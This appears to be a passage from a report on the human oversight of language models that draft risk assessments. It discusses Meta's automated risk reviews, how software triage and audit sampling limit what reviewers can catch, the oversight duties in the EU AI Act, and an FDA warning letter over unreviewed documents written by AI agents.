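The first expert check should come right after the system description, because every later step depends on that description. Asking the expert a question that she can't answer by clicking "approve" would also help. For example, a pharmacist reviewing a chatbot could list everyone who might type a question into it before she reads the description. If she lists parents and the description mentions only patients, she has found a gap before the model lists any hazards.

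After a model ranks the risks, an expert should review some of those below the cut-off as well as those above it. Suppose a hospital will act on the top ten of forty risks. A reviewer who reads only those ten can find risks that the model overrated, but not those it wrongly left out. Below the cut-off, she should start with risks that combine severe harm with low likelihood, where a single wrong rating may have kept a serious risk out of the top ten.

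Software can enforce the checks. The meta-STPA tool, for example, blocks the export of a report with errors until an engineer gives a reason. A manager could also record how long each check took, since approving forty entries in two minutes would suggest that nobody read them.

### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to use automatic clearance on a large scale. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the US broadcaster NPR in May 2025, describes internal documents according to which the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve new features and updates before billions of users received them. The assessments cover questions such as whether a feature violates privacy, harms minors or spreads misleading content.

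Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision". The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet, and the team itself verifies before launch that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and NPR reports that the product teams decide when to ask for it. The documents also show that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make the decisions for products and user data in the European Union.

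Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions on projects that nobody has reviewed. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, went further and told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that AI makes no risk decisions at Meta. By his account, people set a product's requirements in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and the system applies them so that nobody has to remember them. Issues that the system flags, or that no rule covers, go to a person. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

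These statements are compatible with NPR's report if about 90% of Meta's reviews count as low-risk. If so, the assurance that Meta automates only low-risk decisions means little without an explanation of how decisions are classified as low-risk. Sherman also says the system sends difficult cases to people, but NPR reports that a product team can largely choose whether to ask for a manual review.

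Critics inside and outside the company objected to that choice. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not evaluate them primarily on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. According to NPR, Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. A former executive expected Meta to launch more products with less scrutiny, and so to cause more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thinks a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI, provided people check it.

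The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, made a more fundamental objection. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns from its training. They add that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve. The first claim is too strong, since GPT-4 has listed uses of facial recognition that a literature review would have missed. The second is a serious problem if Meta trains the system on its old decisions, but Sherman describes rules that people write. Those rules can still be too lenient, and software would then apply them to every product. EPIC wants regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that outsiders can examine which risks the company accepts.

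In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. In most cases, AI does a first pass, while experts check it for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact issues. The stated goal is to make manual processes the fallback instead of the default. The AI also scans product proposals for problems, suggests solutions and fills in documents in advance.

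The last of these functions affects how much Sherman's assurance is worth. In an invented example, a team builds a feature that shows users which of their friends are nearby, and the form asks whether minors can use it. A model fills in "no" because the project description doesn't mention age, so the rules for minors never apply. The model's mistake decides the outcome even though people wrote every rule.

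None of these accounts gives an error rate, such as the share of automatically cleared projects that a human assessor would have stopped. They also omit how many cleared projects Meta audits, who selects them, and what the audits found. Protti writes that AI helps teams address concerns faster and more accurately, but he gives no accuracy figures from before or after the change. The human assessors' error rate matters too, because with tens of thousands of reviews a year they must also have missed things. Without error rates for both the old and new processes, the critics' prediction of worse reviews and Meta's claim of better ones are equally hard to check.

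### Why the triage step carries the most weight

Triage is the step that decides which cases a person will see. Suppose a company handles 10,000 reviews a year, of which 200 involve a serious problem. The software clears 9,000 cases and sends 1,000 to experts. It recognises 90% of the serious cases, and the experts find the problem in 85% of those they receive (all numbers are invented):

| | Serious cases |
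|---|---|
| In all reviews | 200 |
| Cleared by the software | 20 |
| Sent to experts | 180 |
| Found by the experts | 153 |

Better experts could find up to 27 more cases, but they will never see the 20 that the software cleared. A missed case counts the same in the total at either step, but a case that reaches an expert leaves a record, and a colleague or manager may still question the result. A case that the software clears goes straight to launch, and the company first hears of the problem from its users.

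Triage also requires judging a case before anyone has analysed it, and models are often poor at this. In the test with car hazards, models that wrote out their reasoning put about two in five of the most serious events in the lowest class. Product reviews are a different task, but at that rate the software in this example would clear about 80 of the 200 serious cases.

A company can reduce the danger by using facts about a change, instead of the model's risk score, to decide which cases go to an expert. Any change that involves children, a new kind of personal data or a new group of users would go to a person, even if the model rates it as harmless. Such rules are crude and will send many harmless cases to the experts, which reduces the saving. The rules also depend on correct facts, so someone other than the product team or the model that filled in the form should check a few of the answers.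 The hospital could apply the same principle to its chatbot by letting spelling corrections go through automatically and sending any change to an answer about doses to the pharmacist.

### What a clean sample proves

An audit of cleared cases can reveal how often triage fails, but it takes more cases than one might expect. If a share p of all cleared cases is wrong, and an auditor draws n of them at random, then:

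chance that the whole sample is clean = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit on the error rate p is the rate at which a sample of n items would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. For small p, that chance, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. The rule of thumb for the hospital's filter test therefore puts the upper limit at 3 / n.

| Clean cases in the sample | Error rate is below | Wrong clearances possible among 9,000 |
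|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 450 |
| 300 | 1% | 90 |
| 1,350 | 0.22% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

Finding no errors in 60 cases shows only that the error rate is below 5%, though it may look more reassuring in a report to the board. In the triage example, the software wrongly cleared 20 of 9,000 cases, so a sample of 60 would have only about a one in eight chance of including any of them.

If the auditor does find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n, so one wrong clearance among 60 means the true rate could be nearly 8%. If a manager dismisses the error as an exception and keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors, that last sample does not show that the true rate is low.

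The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles, so finding no errors in 60 cases shows only that the rate is below about 10%. Auditors should therefore assess each case before they see the software's verdict and reasons, although this takes longer than reading a finished assessment.

A random sample from all cases gives very little information about a small group. If 500 of the 9,000 cleared cases involve minors, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 17 of them. Even if all 17 were cleared correctly, the error rate in that group could be as high as one in six. The company can draw a separate sample from the 500, but it should still randomly sample the other cases, because nobody knows which ordinary-looking group contains the errors.

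Audits suit organisations with many small assessments. Shebl's group estimated that a hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, so repeating 60 of them would take 5,760 hours, or roughly three years for one person. A company with one large plant can instead have an engineer check 60 random rows from its HAZOP worksheet. This gives an upper limit on the share of wrong rows, but not on missing scenarios, since they aren't in the worksheet to be sampled. To look for those, an engineer has to analyse a few sections of the plant from scratch.

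An audit result is also valid only for the version of the system that was audited. If the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt, the count of clean cases starts again at zero. A company that changes its prompts every week can't collect 300 clean cases for one version unless it audits at least that many within a week.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act contains two relevant duties for AI systems it calls high-risk. Article 9, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System* reproduces in its original wording, requires a documented risk management system throughout the AI system's life. This system must include identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These steps do not forbid a provider (the developer of the AI system) from having a language model draft the analysis, but the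 provider remains responsible for the result.

Article 14 covers human oversight while the system is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation and accuracy, have been applied.

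If the hospital chatbot counts as high-risk, Article 14 applies to the pharmacist who oversees its answers to patients. It applies to the engineer who reviews a model's draft of the hazard analysis only if the drafting tool is itself a high-risk system, and a tool probably doesn't become one just because its subject is risk.

The EU AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of mentioning the bias in the Act. Awareness is a modest requirement, because a pharmacist can know all about automation bias and still not think of parents who ask on behalf of a child. Article 14 prescribes a specific arrangement only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification from such a system before anyone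 acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explain. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

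Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, engineers consider whether a fault in a software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to notice the problem. When a model drafts a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), that likelihood depends on how experts oversee it, and a company could use the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch as evidence. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been drafting a technical specification on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A customer can make such a specification part of a contract, although it is not law.

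Tobin (2026) warns in *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* that employers can face serious compliance risks if nobody reviews their AI-written workplace safety policies and procedures. This is a trade magazine article, so it carries less weight than a regulator's decision.

In a related case, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA treated the company's failure to review these documents as a violation of existing manufacturing rules. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work.

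The letter cites unreviewed AI-written documents, but they were not risk assessments, and AI was only one of many problems. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* quotes a lawyer who considers the letter a traditional enforcement action that happened to involve AI heavily.

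The case included an omission similar to a missing risk. The company had never validated its production process, meaning it had never shown that the process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who read every document the agent had written might have corrected mistakes in them, but none of them covered validation. To notice the omission, she would have needed to check the documents against the FDA's rules or her own list of what a drug manufacturer has to do.
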